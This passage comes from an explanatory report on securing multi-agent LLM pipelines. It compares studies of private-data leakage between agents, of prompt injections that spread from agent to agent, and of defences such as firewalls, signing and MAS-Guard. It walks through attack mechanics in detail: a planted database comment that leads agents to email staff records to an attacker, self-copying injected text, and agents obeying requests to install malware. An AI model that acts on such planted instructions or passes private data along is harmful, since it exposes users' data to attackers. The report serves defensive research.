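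ActPlane is designed to combine coverage with understanding. An agent that has read the project and the request translates the written rule into a precise one, and the kernel enforces it. The agent cannot change rules loaded before it starts, so an attacker who influences it can weaken only the rules it wrote for itself. When a block came with an explanation of which rule the agent had broken and how to comply, the agent complied after 97.7% of detections, compared with 31.4% when it received only a refusal.

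Most products are placed where their coverage is narrow. Toyoda and colleagues classified several dozen systems, mostly from documentation, and gateways formed the largest group. Fourteen entries are gateways that leave other network traffic open, including Microsoft's Foundry when it routes MCP tools. Only two entries are at the kernel level, and one of them isolates programs without evaluating what they do. Gateways are probably more common because a company can sell one as a service, while a kernel tool has to run on the same machine as the agent. The list counts products, not users, so it doesn't show how many agents run behind a gateway alone.

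Claude Code has two controls that cover different paths. According to Anthropic's documentation, its sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access, contains shell commands and any processes they start. The built-in tools for files and web pages run outside the sandbox and follow permission rules. The sandbox is off by default. The University of Vermont warns its staff that both routes lead to the same files, and that a control on one "does not automatically cover the other." Someone who blocks the file-reading tool from opening a folder of salary records may still have left the folder open to a one-line shell command.

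### Information that stays inside the pipeline

A checkpoint can also be well placed to check every action and still miss most of the private data in circulation. In *AgentLeak*, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) measured how much a check on the final output would miss. They wrote 1,000 scenarios, split evenly between healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. In the multi-agent runs, a coordinator and a worker received a task and a store of private data. The median store had 29 fields, of which the task needed three. Two specialists rated every field, and the allowed list included only those that both considered at least probably necessary. Any other field that appeared in a message, in shared memory or in the final output counted as a leak.

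El Yagoubi and colleagues ran the scenarios on five models between October 2025 and January 2026 and obtained 4,979 usable traces (records of runs). At least one leak appeared in 27.2% of final outputs, 46.7% of memories and 68.8% of the traces' messages between agents. Agents usually paraphrased the private data, so simple pattern matching would have found only 18% of the leaks. A judging model found the rest. An expert who reviewed 100 of the detections agreed with 94.

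Checks on the output alone miss about 60% of the traces that leak. The paper's headline figure, that they "miss 41.7% of violations," understates this because it uses the wrong denominator. In 2,076 traces, the output was clean but a message or memory leaked. That is 41.7% of all 4,979 traces, including those with no leak. Since 68.9% of traces leaked somewhere and 27.2% leaked in the output, the share of leaking traces missed is 41.7/68.9, or about 60%.

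The share varies a lot between models. The last column below shows the traces that leaked internally but had a clean output, as a fraction of all traces that leaked.

| Model | Final output leaked | Messages leaked | Output clean, internal leak | Leaking traces that an output check misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.3% | 28.1% | 24.8% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 17.2% | 76.8% | 59.6% | 78% |
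| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.9% | 67.8% | 41.3% | 61% |
| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 96.2% | 48.7% | 51% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 41.2% | 75.3% | 34.2% | 45% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked least by every measure, yet an output check would have missed a larger share of its leaks than of any other model's. A model that has learned to withhold sensitive information from users may not withhold it from other agents. If newer models leak even less in their outputs, an output check may find very few problems while revealing little about leaks inside the pipeline.

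An output check can also make the wrong design look better. El Yagoubi and colleagues ran each scenario with a single agent too, and its final output leaked 43.2% of the time. A builder who monitored only outputs would see the rate fall to 27.2% after switching to two agents, and would consider that an improvement. But the two-agent rate was 68.9% when leaks in messages and memory were included. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a single agent has no messages to leak and the two-agent version received more structured instructions.

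Attacks had little effect on the overall leak rate. Messages leaked in 69.3% of traces with no attack and in 66.3% of those with the strongest attacks. The paper *PRISM* (2026) describes how secrets such as access keys leak in ordinary work. One agent retrieves a key that the task does not require, and the key enters the context that all the agents share. It can then reappear in a summary, generated code, a log or the final answer.

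The exact rates are uncertain. In a smaller set of runs across four agent frameworks, without attacks, only 28% to 35% of messages leaked. El Yagoubi and colleagues attribute the difference to attacks in the main experiment, but their own breakdown rules that out, so the gap has no good explanation. The order of the channels by leak rate can also change. In scenarios they selected for testing filters, 48% of unprotected outputs leaked, compared with 31% for messages and memory. The five models are also old by late-2026 standards.

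### Is internal sharing a leak?

The largest dispute is over what AgentLeak counts as a leak. When the database agent sends individual salaries to an orchestrator that needs only averages, AgentLeak records a leak even if nobody outside the company sees them. A builder whose orchestrator already has permission to read the salary table would probably object.

El Yagoubi and colleagues anticipate this. They distinguish a breach of policy, in which an agent shares more than the task needs, from an actual breach of confidentiality, in which data reaches someone unauthorised. Their benchmark mostly measures breaches of policy. They defend this strict standard by arguing that European, American and Quebec privacy rules also limit unnecessary use of data inside an organisation, and that every extra copy is another that an attacker could steal or careless logging could expose. They concede that a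 company that fully trusts its agents and secures its logs may find the sharing acceptable.

Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026), in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, reject the definition. They argue that a violation occurs only when data reaches an agent that lacks permission to hold it. They took 485 of AgentLeak's scenarios, added agents that the original permissions did not cover, and tracked one protected field in each scenario. The field reached an added agent in 57.1% to 65.8% of runs with GPT-5-mini, depending on how the agents were connected, and in 9.3% to 11.5% with Gemini-3.7-Flash. The problem therefore persists in newer models under a narrower definition, though its size depends heavily on the model.

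Their test can't show how many of AgentLeak's leaks would no longer count under the narrower definition. They chose each tracked field from those the scenario forbids and gave the added agents no permissions, so almost any transfer had to count as a violation. When they compared eight agent frameworks, removing the authorised transfers lowered the overall leak rate only from 21.63% to 21.44%.

With the same model and scenarios, the AutoGen framework leaked at a rate of 43.38%, compared with 0.48% for OpenAI's Agents SDK and 0.29% for Google's development kit. Across the frameworks as a group, the outputs users see leaked much less than tool traffic, stored files, messages and memory.

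Part of the variation may come from how a framework passes information along. Ogundoyin and Ikram looked at runs where the protected field had to go through an intermediate agent to reach an added one. The field reached the added agent in 2.8% of these runs in AutoGen and 60.3% in LangGraph. In AutoGen, each agent has to repeat the value in a new message, and often it doesn't. LangGraph keeps a shared state that later agents can read. Other differences between the frameworks could also contribute, but the result suggests that a builder can't estimate the hidden traffic from a diagram of which agents send messages to each other.

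In a smaller measurement, AgentLeak sampled 100 scenarios per model and found that agents passed sensitive data to outside tools in 62% to 86% of cases. This result is hard to dismiss under either definition, because a call to an outside service takes the data out of the pipeline, where trust between the agents doesn't protect it. In more than 65% of the scenarios, private data went into a tool call or a log while the final reply stayed clean. A check on the reply to the user would have missed the data sent to tools, which a check on the tool's inputs could have read before it left.

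## How does an injected instruction pass from one model to the next?

The internal messages that leak private data can also carry an attacker's instruction. The instruction spreads when a model reads planted text and then copies or paraphrases it into something that another model reads. The attacker doesn't need access to the internal messages. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) compared three studies of spreading attacks, and in all three the compromised agent relayed the attack through its normal interface.

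### From the database row to the mail agent

In the salary request, the planted comment has to get past three agents before the staff records reach the outside address.

1. The database agent's model receives its role description, its assignment and the returned rows as one stretch of text, so nothing marks the comment as mere data. The row's origin raises no suspicion either, because it came from the company's own database in answer to the agent's own query. If the model takes the comment for an instruction, it runs a second query for the full records. The database permits this if the user who made the request may see them.
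2. The database agent reports to the orchestrator. The report holds the averages, the records and a remark that the summary must also go to a second address. An orchestrator expects its subagents to mention practical conditions, such as a missing month or a required format, and an extra recipient looks like one more of these. The demand now comes from a member of the team instead of a comments field, and possibly in new words.
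3. The orchestrator briefs the mail agent, naming two recipients and attaching a file. The briefing stands in for the user's request, and subagents normally carry out an orchestrator's instructions without verifying them independently, as the same survey notes.
4. The mail agent calls the sending tool. It has seen neither the row nor the user's request, so it has nothing to compare the briefing with.

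The decisive loss happens at step 2, which omits that the demand came from a comments field. This problem is part of why Claude Code's auto mode checks both ends of a handoff.

The attack depends on agents writing to each other in free text, and many do. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) examined 15 academic designs for trading agents and found that 10 pass free text between roles. A report limited to department names and averages would have no field for a second recipient.

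### Text that copies itself

*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) gave an early demonstration of this kind of spread. The planted text contained instructions for each agent to drop its task, do work suited to its tools, and repeat the whole text to the next agent. It also included a note in which stolen data accumulated. In the data-theft version, an agent that read documents picked up the text, an agent with database access added records to the note, and an agent that wrote code sent them out.

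The test pipeline was a chain of agents in which the first read emails, PDFs or web pages and later ones planned, summarised, edited and wrote. Lee and Tiwari wrote 120 user instructions and paired each with planted text for three other goals (scams, manipulated content and malware links), which gave 360 pairs. They ran these on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The spread of planted text depended heavily on how much of the conversation each agent could read. When all agents shared the full history, the text could reach later agents even if no agent repeated it. When agents saw only part of the history, text that told agents to copy it succeeded about 20% less often, and text without that instruction rarely got beyond the second agent. Limiting the history therefore slows an attack but doesn't stop one that uses self-copying text. In data theft with a shared history and more than three agents, text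 without the copying instruction worked better, probably because copying was one more task that an agent could get wrong.

A model that follows instructions accurately also relays injected ones accurately. Attacks succeeded more often against GPT-4o than against GPT-3.5, even though GPT-4o was better at recognising them. When attacks on GPT-4o failed, the model had usually ignored the planted text, whereas GPT-3.5 tended to garble the text or apply the user's request to it.

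A second experiment tested memory, so it bears on the note that the orchestrator saves for next month. Simulated townspeople talked in pairs and recalled three memories at a time, chosen by recency, relevance and an importance score from 1 to 10 that a model assigned. GPT-4o gave the planted text an average importance of 1.94, and the infection died out. But when a model ranks memories, an attacker can instruct that model too. When the planted text did this, its score rose to 10, and the infection reached everyone in a town of ten by turn 4.7 on average.

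### The salary pipeline, measured

A text that demands to be repeated in full is conspicuous, but *OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attack can cross several agents without such a demand. The paper's test system was almost identical to the salary pipeline, with an orchestrator, a database agent and a mail agent. The employee database had a public table and a private one containing Social Security numbers, and the database agent could read the private table only for a privileged user.

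The attacker in this test lacks that privilege. They plant text in a department-name field of the public table and wait until a privileged colleague asks an ordinary question, such as which department Mark works in. The access control works as designed but doesn't stop the attack, because the agent acts with the colleague's permissions.

Naik and colleagues wrote ten attack texts, each in two versions, one that used knowledge of the database's layout and one that did not. They ran each version ten times for every combination of five user questions and three database sizes, for a total of 3,000 runs per model. They counted a run as a success only if the correct numbers arrived at the attacker's address. The table gives the number of queries per successful theft, as a range over the three database sizes.

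| Model in all three roles | Attacker knows the layout | Attacker doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 4–6 | 7–9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9–17 | 14–20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17–23 | 34–56 |
| o4-mini | 500, or no success | No success |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No success | No success |

Hiding the layout made the attack harder but stopped it only for o4-mini, which was already close to immune. Naik and colleagues add that even a success rate of one in 500 could expose the data of a 100-person company within five days. That assumes each employee makes one vulnerable query a day, which is a lot of queries for a single planted row to affect, but an attacker can plant more than one.

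Naik and colleagues' most useful result for deciding where to place checks comes from mixing models. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attack when it filled all three roles. With Claude as orchestrator and GPT-4.1-mini in the two roles below it, a theft succeeded about once in every 6 to 16 queries. Naik and colleagues explain that GPT-4.1-mini's paraphrase of the planted instruction obscured its purpose, so Claude saw no sign of the malicious content. When the models swapped roles, four of six settings produced no thefts and the worst produced one in 84 queries.

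The swap changed the database agent and the mail agent together, so the test can't separate their contributions. Still, it suggests that giving the cheapest model to the agent that reads outside data is a poor way to save money, because even a strong orchestrator can't recover evidence that an earlier paraphrase removed.

Adding an orchestrator can make an attack more likely to succeed. Naik and colleagues also ran the database agent alone, with an attack that copied private data into the public table. With GPT-4.1, the attack succeeded once in 167 to 250 queries. With an orchestrator between the user and the same agent, it succeeded once in 42 to 63. GPT-4.1-mini also became more vulnerable, while Gemini 2.5 Flash became slightly safer. Some of these rates come from only two or three successes, but they are enough to conclude that testing one agent alone is a poor guide to the safety of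 the pipeline it will join.

### Do models obey agents where they refuse users?

Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tested 18 models on requests to install malware. The request came from a user, from a poisoned document, or from another agent that had read the poisoned document. Seventeen models gave in to the user, 15 to the document and all 18 to the other agent. (*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) cites 82.4% for obedience between agents from this study, but the study's current version reports 100%.)

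The headline overstates the contrast. Lupinacci and colleagues called a model vulnerable if any attempt succeeded across six prompts, each tried up to three times. By that standard, a model that nearly always refuses gets the same label as one that always complies. Counting the results for each prompt, which are in their appendix, gives a different result.

| Model | Prompts obeyed from a user | From a document | From another agent |
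|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Llama 4 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| GPT-4o | 4 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| All 18 models | 74% | 58% | 81% |

Across all models, obedience rose only from 74% to 81% when the request came from an agent instead of a user, and several models obeyed agents slightly less often than users. The finding still matters because the effect is large in the models that were most careful with users, which are the ones a security-minded builder would choose.

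Lupinacci and colleagues attribute it to trust between agents. Their experiment can't establish that, because the second agent did not receive the same message. The prompts from users and documents surrounded the command with pressure and odd phrasing meant to override the model's caution, while the calling agent passed on only the command. The second agent's role description also stated that other agents would invoke it to complete operations. A model that refused the user might therefore have obeyed the agent because the suspicious wording was gone. This would be the same effect as the paraphrase in OMNI-LEAK. Either explanation should worry a builder, but they call for different remedies. Training models to distrust other agents would do little about a request that no longer looks suspicious.

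Lupinacci and colleagues found that a narrower tool helped in one case. When the second agent could only run a network test, none of the three models they tried executed the hidden command, because the agent extracted only the address the tool needed. All three failed again with a file-search tool that had an option for running other programs.

### When one agent is already compromised

*ACIArena* (An, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the attacker controls one agent or one channel. The benchmark has 1,356 cases built from 28 attacks, which enter through an agent's input, its role description or a message in transit. The attacks aim to divert the system to another task, spoil its answer or extract confidential information. The targets are six published multi-agent systems working on mathematics, programming, science and medicine.

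With GPT-4o-mini on programming tasks, the diversion attacks succeeded every time against MetaGPT and LLM Debate, 48% of the time against AgentVerse, and 20% of the time against CAMEL. CAMEL's low rate is weak evidence that it resists attacks, because it solved only 14% of the programming tasks when nobody attacked it. An and colleagues suspect that it often failed to carry out the attacker's instructions for the same reason that it failed to carry out the user's.

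The connections between agents predict little on their own about whether an attack will succeed. In a separate experiment, An and colleagues kept the connections fixed and changed the agents' role descriptions, and an attack that had almost always succeeded became largely ineffective. Systems with a critic, an agent that reviews the others' work, generally resisted attacks better, but the critic can itself be attacked. In CAMEL with GPT-4o, losing the critic to the attacker did the most damage when the goal was to divert the task. For each of the other two goals, losing a different agent did the most damage, so a builder who guards only the most important agent first has to guess the attacker's goal.

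Newer models haven't closed this gap. Kachuee and colleagues ran 1,000 ACIArena attacks against GPT-5.6-Terra with no checks in place and measured a success rate of 24.0%. On their reconstruction of OMNI-LEAK, the same model had an exposure score of 0.1%, where 100% means complete theft, and Grok-4.3 scored 16.3%. The benchmarks differ in tasks and scoring, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the results may mean that recent models have become much harder to mislead with a planted row, while a team with one compromised agent remains fairly easy to mislead.

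ACIArena also tests a small classifier trained to recognise prompt injections. Adding it did not reduce the success rate of attacks that divert the task, which rose from 93% to 96% in AutoGen and from 79% to 91% in MetaGPT. An attack from outside usually has to get a model to abandon its instructions, which leaves recognisable phrasing. A compromised agent can instead send a teammate a request worded like ordinary work. An and colleagues report that such messages can be indistinguishable from harmless ones.

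Another common defence repeats the user's task around each message. In MetaGPT, it cut diversion from 79% to 10% but raised the theft of confidential information from 60% to 72%, an increase that a builder testing only diversion would have missed. An and colleagues explain that the demand in a theft attack is hidden within the legitimate task, so repeating the task also reinforces the demand.

Their own defence, ACI-Sentinel, uses a model to cut the agent's output down to what the task requires after each step, without trying to recognise attacks. In AutoGen this reduced diversion from 93% to 8% and theft from 54% to 0.2%. Spoiled answers fell only from 96% to 83%, and in AgentVerse they became more common. This is to be expected, since a wrong number is just as relevant to the task as a right one. The gains may also depend on the model or the set-up. When Kachuee and colleagues tried ACI-Sentinel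 with GPT-5.6-Terra, the overall success rate on ACIArena fell from 24.0% to 22.5%, which is within the margin of error.

### What a signature proves

An orchestrator's briefing can look like a user's request, so one possible remedy is to label each message with its author. Lee and Tiwari tried the simplest version, which puts the sending agent's name in front of its message. On its own, this lowered the success of their attack by only 5%, which makes sense because a model that knows who wrote a message still has to decide whether to follow it. Combining names with a method that inserts special symbols into text from other agents stopped every attack in their test, although the symbols alone let 76% through once Lee and Tiwari had adapted the attack to them. They did not use automatically optimised attacks, which they expect could succeed more often.

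An attacker can also fake a name, but a cryptographic signature is much harder to fake. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) report that signing messages cut the rate of injection between agents from 31% to 2.8%. Each signed message also carried a provenance record, which lists the agents and the task behind it. Their pipeline for analysing financial documents had six agents: an orchestrator, one each for retrieval, code, analysis and compliance, and one that writes the output. They tried 14 types of attack, with 50 texts each, on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, and reported the highest rate among the three models.

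The table shows the share of attempts in which an agent acted outside its permitted scope. The attacks in the last column manipulate how the orchestrator assigns tasks, combines results or ends a run.

| Defence | User's input | Tool outputs | Messages between agents | Orchestrator's coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompts only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Message signing | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
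| Filters at agent boundaries | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Tools limited by role | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Detection of unusual traffic | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

Signing gave no protection against instructions in tool outputs, the most successful attack category, which includes the salary attack. The database agent reads the planted row, accepts it as true, writes a misleading report and signs it with its own valid key. The orchestrator verifies the signature, which correctly identifies the database agent as the report's author, and then briefs the mail agent in an equally authentic message.

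This makes the 2.8% hard to accept as stated. In one of the four attacks in that column, a compromised agent puts instructions into its own output. Paul and Nandy say that signing prevents this because injected instructions cannot forge a signature, but a compromised agent does not need to forge one. They also credit signing with stopping only three of the four attacks. The fourth, in which an agent floods the receiver with text until its instructions drop out of view, succeeded 28% of the time without defences. If signing stopped the other three completely and had no effect on the fourth, the average would be 7%, not 2.8%. The test may have inserted many of its messages from outside, without a key, in which case signing would work as reported, but Paul and Nandy do not explain this.

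The filter results are also odd. A filter at every agent boundary cut injection through tool outputs from 43% to 9.5% but left injection between agents unchanged at 31%. This agrees with An and colleagues' finding that detectors overlook messages between agents, but the filter also limited message length, which should have reduced the flooding attack. The overall result has a smaller discrepancy. Paul and Nandy report a 4.2% attack success rate with all four defences, while their table averages about 3.2%. They used a fixed set of attack texts, so a determined attacker would probably exceed both rates.

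Signing is still worth using against some attacks. It stops an outsider who alters messages in transit, one of ACIArena's three entry points, and it stops one agent from posing as another. But the certificate authority, the service that vouches for each agent's identity, then needs protection too. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (2025) warns that attackers who compromise it can impersonate agents.

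The provenance record could help more with the salary request than the signature could. If the record noted that the second recipient came from a free-text field, a check could refuse to let text from that field determine an address. The record would have to track individual pieces of information through every paraphrase, because a list of contributing agents is not enough. Some designs attempt this by keeping untrusted data from steering the agent at all.

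The limit applies to any defence that looks for a bad sender. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* describes fabricated legal citations that spread because lawyers cite them in good faith. Isolating compromised participants can't stop this, because the lawyers passing on the citations aren't compromised.

### Filtering what enters and leaves a tool

If evidence of an attack fades with each paraphrase, the best place to look for it is before the first model reads the text. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) tests two filters between an agent and its tools, called firewalls, both of which are language models. The tool-output firewall receives the user's task and a tool's result, and removes anything that looks like an instruction before the agent reads the result. The tool-input firewall removes information the task doesn't need from the agent's tool calls.

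In the salary request, the first check would delete the comment from the row. If it missed the comment, the second check could still remove the staff records from the outgoing email.

On AgentDojo, a benchmark with 949 security tests in banking, travel, Slack and office work, the results with GPT-4o were as follows.

| Set-up | Harmless tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success |
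|---|---|---|---|
| No firewall | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| Tool-input firewall | 70.0% | 50.0% | 18.2% |
| Tool-output firewall | 74.1% | 69.2% | 0% |
| Both | 58.4% | 58.6% | 0% |

The tool-output firewall stopped every attack and helped agents complete more of their assigned work while under attack. It lowered scores on harmless tasks by about nine points, although the margins of error overlap. Adding the tool-input firewall did not measurably improve security and lowered scores by another 16 points, because it often deleted information the task needed. These results favor installing only the tool-output firewall.

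Bhagwatkar and colleagues warn against relying on the zero attack success rate, which they argue such a simple defence can reach because the benchmarks are too easy. They also found faults in the tests. Agent Security Bench, where their firewall left 16.3% of attacks successful, counts any use of certain tools as a successful attack, even when the use is harmless. InjecAgent replays fixed tool calls and can't measure whether the agent still does its job. Its "enhanced" attacks worked less well than its basic ones, probably because they look obviously malicious. The AgentDojo result comes from a single standard attack that nobody had adapted to the firewall. Bhagwatkar and colleagues propose testing in stages, ending with a model that keeps rewriting the attack in response to the defence.

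These tests also involve a single agent with a trustworthy user, and both firewalls rely on that user's request. A tool-input firewall on the mail agent would normally receive the orchestrator's briefing as the task, and would leave in anything the briefing names. Like any check on the sending tool, it needs the user's original request, delivered in a way that prevents any agent in the pipeline from changing it.

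## Do checks inside the pipeline stop more attacks than checks at its edges?

Checks inside a pipeline can stop attacks that don't appear in the user's request or the final reply, which checks at the edges would miss. But when an attacker enters the attack as the user, a check at the edge provides most of the protection. The tests so far suggest that a check helps most where an attack enters, or where forbidden information passes from one agent to another.

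The most detailed comparison comes from Kachuee and colleagues' tests of MAS-Guard, which has a local layer and a system layer that a builder can switch on separately. The local layer checks agent by agent, and the system layer checks across agents under one central policy. Both work inside the pipeline, so the tests compare two kinds of internal check rather than internal checks with a single check at the edge.

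### MAS-Guard's two layers

The local layer runs inside each agent whose software has hooks for outside code. It has three checks, all of which use the same judging model, Google's Gemma-4-26B, with different instructions:

- The user-input check reads what the user typed and blocks prompt injections.
- The tool-result check reads what a tool returned, with the user's latest message as context, and blocks text that tries to give the agent orders.
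- The tool-call check reads a proposed action, unless the builder has marked the tool as read-only. If the action doesn't fit the user's task, it asks the user to confirm.

In the salary request, the tool-result check has the best chance of stopping the attack, because it reads the planted row before the database agent does. If it misses the row, the tool-call check probably won't stop the attack either. That check judges whether the type of action fits the task, but under its instructions it doesn't judge whether the destination is authorised. The user asked for an email, so an email with an extra recipient could pass.

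The system layer uses written contracts called charters. Each charter defines a role by its objective, the message formats it may send and receive, the content it must not handle, and the capabilities it may use. A central configuration, the control plane, links each running agent to a charter and lists which agents may contact which. When one agent messages another, the system layer checks the message against the sender's output rules and the receiver's input rules. Code checks the routes, formats and capabilities, and a judging model checks the content.

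Kachuee and colleagues suggest a charter for the mail agent that prohibits requests to email anyone the user hasn't authorised. This would cover what the tool-call check misses. One written policy applies at many boundaries, as in Bellovin's firewall scheme.

### What each layer stopped

Kachuee and colleagues ran 6,615 attacks from six benchmarks against agents that used GPT-5.6-Terra, and switched the components on and off. The table gives the attack success rate. The last two columns weight each benchmark's result by its number of attacks.

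| Checks switched on | All six tests | Two single-agent tests | Four multi-agent tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1% | 38.1% | 14.0% |
| Local checks | 7.8% | 5.3% | 10.8% |
| System content checks | 21.7% | 35.3% | 5.5% |
| Fixed rules | 26.4% | 37.4% | 13.3% |
| Local and system content checks | 5.1% | 5.0% | 5.2% |
| All | 4.8% | 4.7% | 5.0% |

Local checks do far better than system content checks in the overall column, but 3,594 of the attacks (54%) come from the two single-agent tests, where there are no messages from other agents for the system layer to check. On the multi-agent tests, the content checks let through about half as many attacks as the local checks. The overall ranking would reverse if single-agent attacks made up less than about 15% of the total.

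The results for each benchmark show the same split.

| Test | Agents | Attacks | No guard | Local checks | System content checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Security Bench | One | 1,270 | 44.6% | 15.0% | 36.6% |
| OverThink | One | 2,324 | 34.5% | 0.0% | 34.6% |
| ACIArena | Several | 1,000 | 24.0% | 23.8% | 12.0% |
| AgentLeak | Several | 666 | 23.1% | 10.2% | 5.7% |
| TAMAS | Several | 355 | 7.6% | 5.9% | 2.0% |
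| OMNI-LEAK, reconstructed | Several | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Local checks work well against attacks like those in OverThink, which hide a puzzle in a retrieved document so that the model wastes computation on it. In one run, a document retrieved for a factual question contained an instruction to solve an unrelated mathematical exercise and put the result in the answer. The tool-result check blocked the document before the agent read it. The instruction was plainly out of place, so the check could detect it without any knowledge of the wider application.

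The opposite happened in an AgentLeak run. An agent drafting a letter sent a reviewer an ordinary-looking draft that contained a Social Security number and asked the reviewer to remember it. The local checks allowed this, but the content check blocked it because the charter specified which information the agents could share. The quiz task described earlier is similar.

Local checks had practically no effect on attacks in the ACIArena benchmark, which fits An and colleagues' finding that a compromised agent's messages can look like ordinary work. In the benchmark's MetaGPT tests, 28.7% of attacks succeeded with local checks alone, and none succeeded once the content checks were added.

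### How far to trust the split

Both halves of this result are weaker than they look in the tables. Kachuee and colleagues gave the system layer no content rules on OverThink, so that layer's 34.6% is the rate for an agent with no working check. OverThink also supplies more than a third of the attacks. Without it, the gap between the overall rates is much smaller, with 12.1% for local checks and 14.7% for content checks.

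On AgentLeak, the bias instead favors the content checks. Their charters took the permitted and forbidden fields from each test scenario, and the benchmark uses the same lists to decide what counts as a leak, so the checks had something close to an answer key. On ACIArena, the charters prohibited disclosing the private identity and credentials that the benchmark's attacks try to extract. Kachuee and colleagues had an AI coding agent write the charters from each benchmark's documentation and from sample cases that they kept out of the final test. They tuned the local checks on 2,200 examples from five other datasets, so the test material was less similar to what those checks were tuned on.

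A real builder can also write specific rules, and arguably should, but a builder knows the application better than the attacks. These charters were written with knowledge of both. TAMAS is probably the fairest of the multi-agent tests because its charters mostly describe job roles, such as a market analyst. The content checks still did better there, although the difference is only about 21 successful attacks against 7.

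Because most of the tests involve a single agent, overall scores also overstate how well other defences protect teams of agents. Kachuee and colleagues tested a simple method that wraps outside text in markers and tells the agent to treat it as data. Overall, 9.0% of attacks succeeded against it, nearly as few as against the local checks. On ACIArena and AgentLeak, which test teams of agents, 22.1% and 23.3% succeeded, about the same as with no guard.

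Fixed rules lowered the overall rate by less than a percentage point, which is within the margin of error. Most of the attacks used permitted routes, valid formats and available tools, so they seldom broke a rule. The rules did catch an ACIArena attack in which a message contained a web address prohibited by the charter. They take almost no resources to run, so it makes sense to keep them for requirements that should hold regardless of what a message means.

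Component tests can undervalue a check because of its position in the pipeline. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (2026) describes a gateway in which replacing one stage's classifier with a much stronger one barely changed the outcome, because almost everything the earlier layers sent to that stage was an attack. But this doesn't explain the poor result for MAS-Guard's fixed rules, which also did little when they ran alone.

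The full system also reduced overall attack success with two other agent models, from 30.6% to 4.2% with Meta's Muse-Glimmer-30B and from 30.9% to 8.8% with Grok-4.3. However, 26.6% of ACIArena attacks still succeeded against Grok. Kachuee and colleagues ran the component test only on GPT-5.6-Terra, so each layer's contribution could differ with other models. No OverThink attacks succeeded against Grok even without a guard, so the local checks' biggest gain would disappear with that model.

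The checks slightly reduced the completion of harmless tasks. With GPT-5.6-Terra, the completion rate fell from 50.0% to 48.4%, and it fell less with the other two models. The paper doesn't break this down by component, so it's unclear which layer is responsible. In one harmless AgentLeak case, the content check blocked a request for collecting too much data, although the request asked for exactly the fields the task permitted.

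All of these results have other limits. Kachuee and colleagues tested their own system and have not published the exact instructions for the local checks. They did not adapt the attacks to MAS-Guard, so a determined attacker would probably do better. The tests had no user to answer the tool-call check's requests for confirmation, so every request stopped the action. Real users might approve some harmful actions, given how readily Claude Code's users approved their prompts.

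The design also assumes that the software connecting the agents is trustworthy and lets the checks observe and intercept its traffic. An attacker who controlled that software could route messages around the system layer. Even with the full design enabled, 11.0% of ACIArena attacks succeeded, compared with 1.2% for FIDES, which keeps untrusted data from reaching the planning model.

### The same check in six places

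MAS-Guard's layers differ in both their position and what they look for, so its results can't isolate the effect of position. *ChannelGuard* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) puts the same check at six places in a pipeline. The pipeline has a planner, several workers that use tools and memory, and a model that combines their answers.

The check compares each sentence with a list of 20 typical attack phrases, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions. It converts both into vectors (lists of numbers that represent meaning) and measures how closely the vectors point in the same direction. It blocks the text if the similarity is 0.60 or more, and passes on only the first two sentences if the similarity is between 0.42 and 0.60. An attack succeeds if a harmless marker phrase appears in the final answer.

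When the attack arrived in the user's request, the check on user input accounted for nearly all of the reduction in attack success. The table shows attack success for two small open models, with each figure based on 30 attacks.

| Checks in place | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 77% |
| All six | 3% | 10% |
| All except the one on user input | 73% | 77% |
| All except any one of the others | 3% | 10% |

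This is the clearest evidence for a check at the edge, but it covers only attacks that enter there, and the planted row in the salary request doesn't enter at the edge.

The check between the tool and the worker blocked all 150 attacks hidden in tool results, 30 on each of five models. The pipeline without checks already resisted 148 of them, so the check prevented only two successful attacks, both on Qwen. A count of blocked attempts can therefore greatly overstate what a check adds.

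Hossain and colleagues argue that such a check is still worth having because the resistance it duplicates may not last. They recorded what stopped each attack when the pipeline had no checks of its own. With GPT-5 on Microsoft's Azure, the cloud provider's filter stopped 54 of 90 tool and memory attacks, and the model stopped the other 36. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which ran without such a filter, stopped all 90. Because both pipelines had a perfect score, a team's test results would not show that it could lose most of its protection by moving from Azure to another provider. A check that belongs to the application would stay in place after the move.

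Some of the inner checks rarely fired. The check on the combined answers, just before the final model, blocked nothing at the standard threshold. The check on the workers' output was more useful against attacks that tried to push all the workers towards the same answer, blocking 30 of 30 on Qwen but only 11 of 30 on Llama. The kind of attack and the check's rule were the same for both models, so the difference probably comes from how each model worded its output.

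For attacks that enter at the pipeline's edge, the quality of a check can matter more than the number of places it runs. When an attacker reworded the attack to avoid the listed phrases, all six phrase-matching checks together had almost no effect. The attack succeeded 60% of the time on Qwen and 57% on Llama, compared with 63% and 57% without any checks. A language-model classifier that read only the user's input stopped every reworded attack on both models, though 43% still got past it on GPT-5.

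### Judging one step is a different skill

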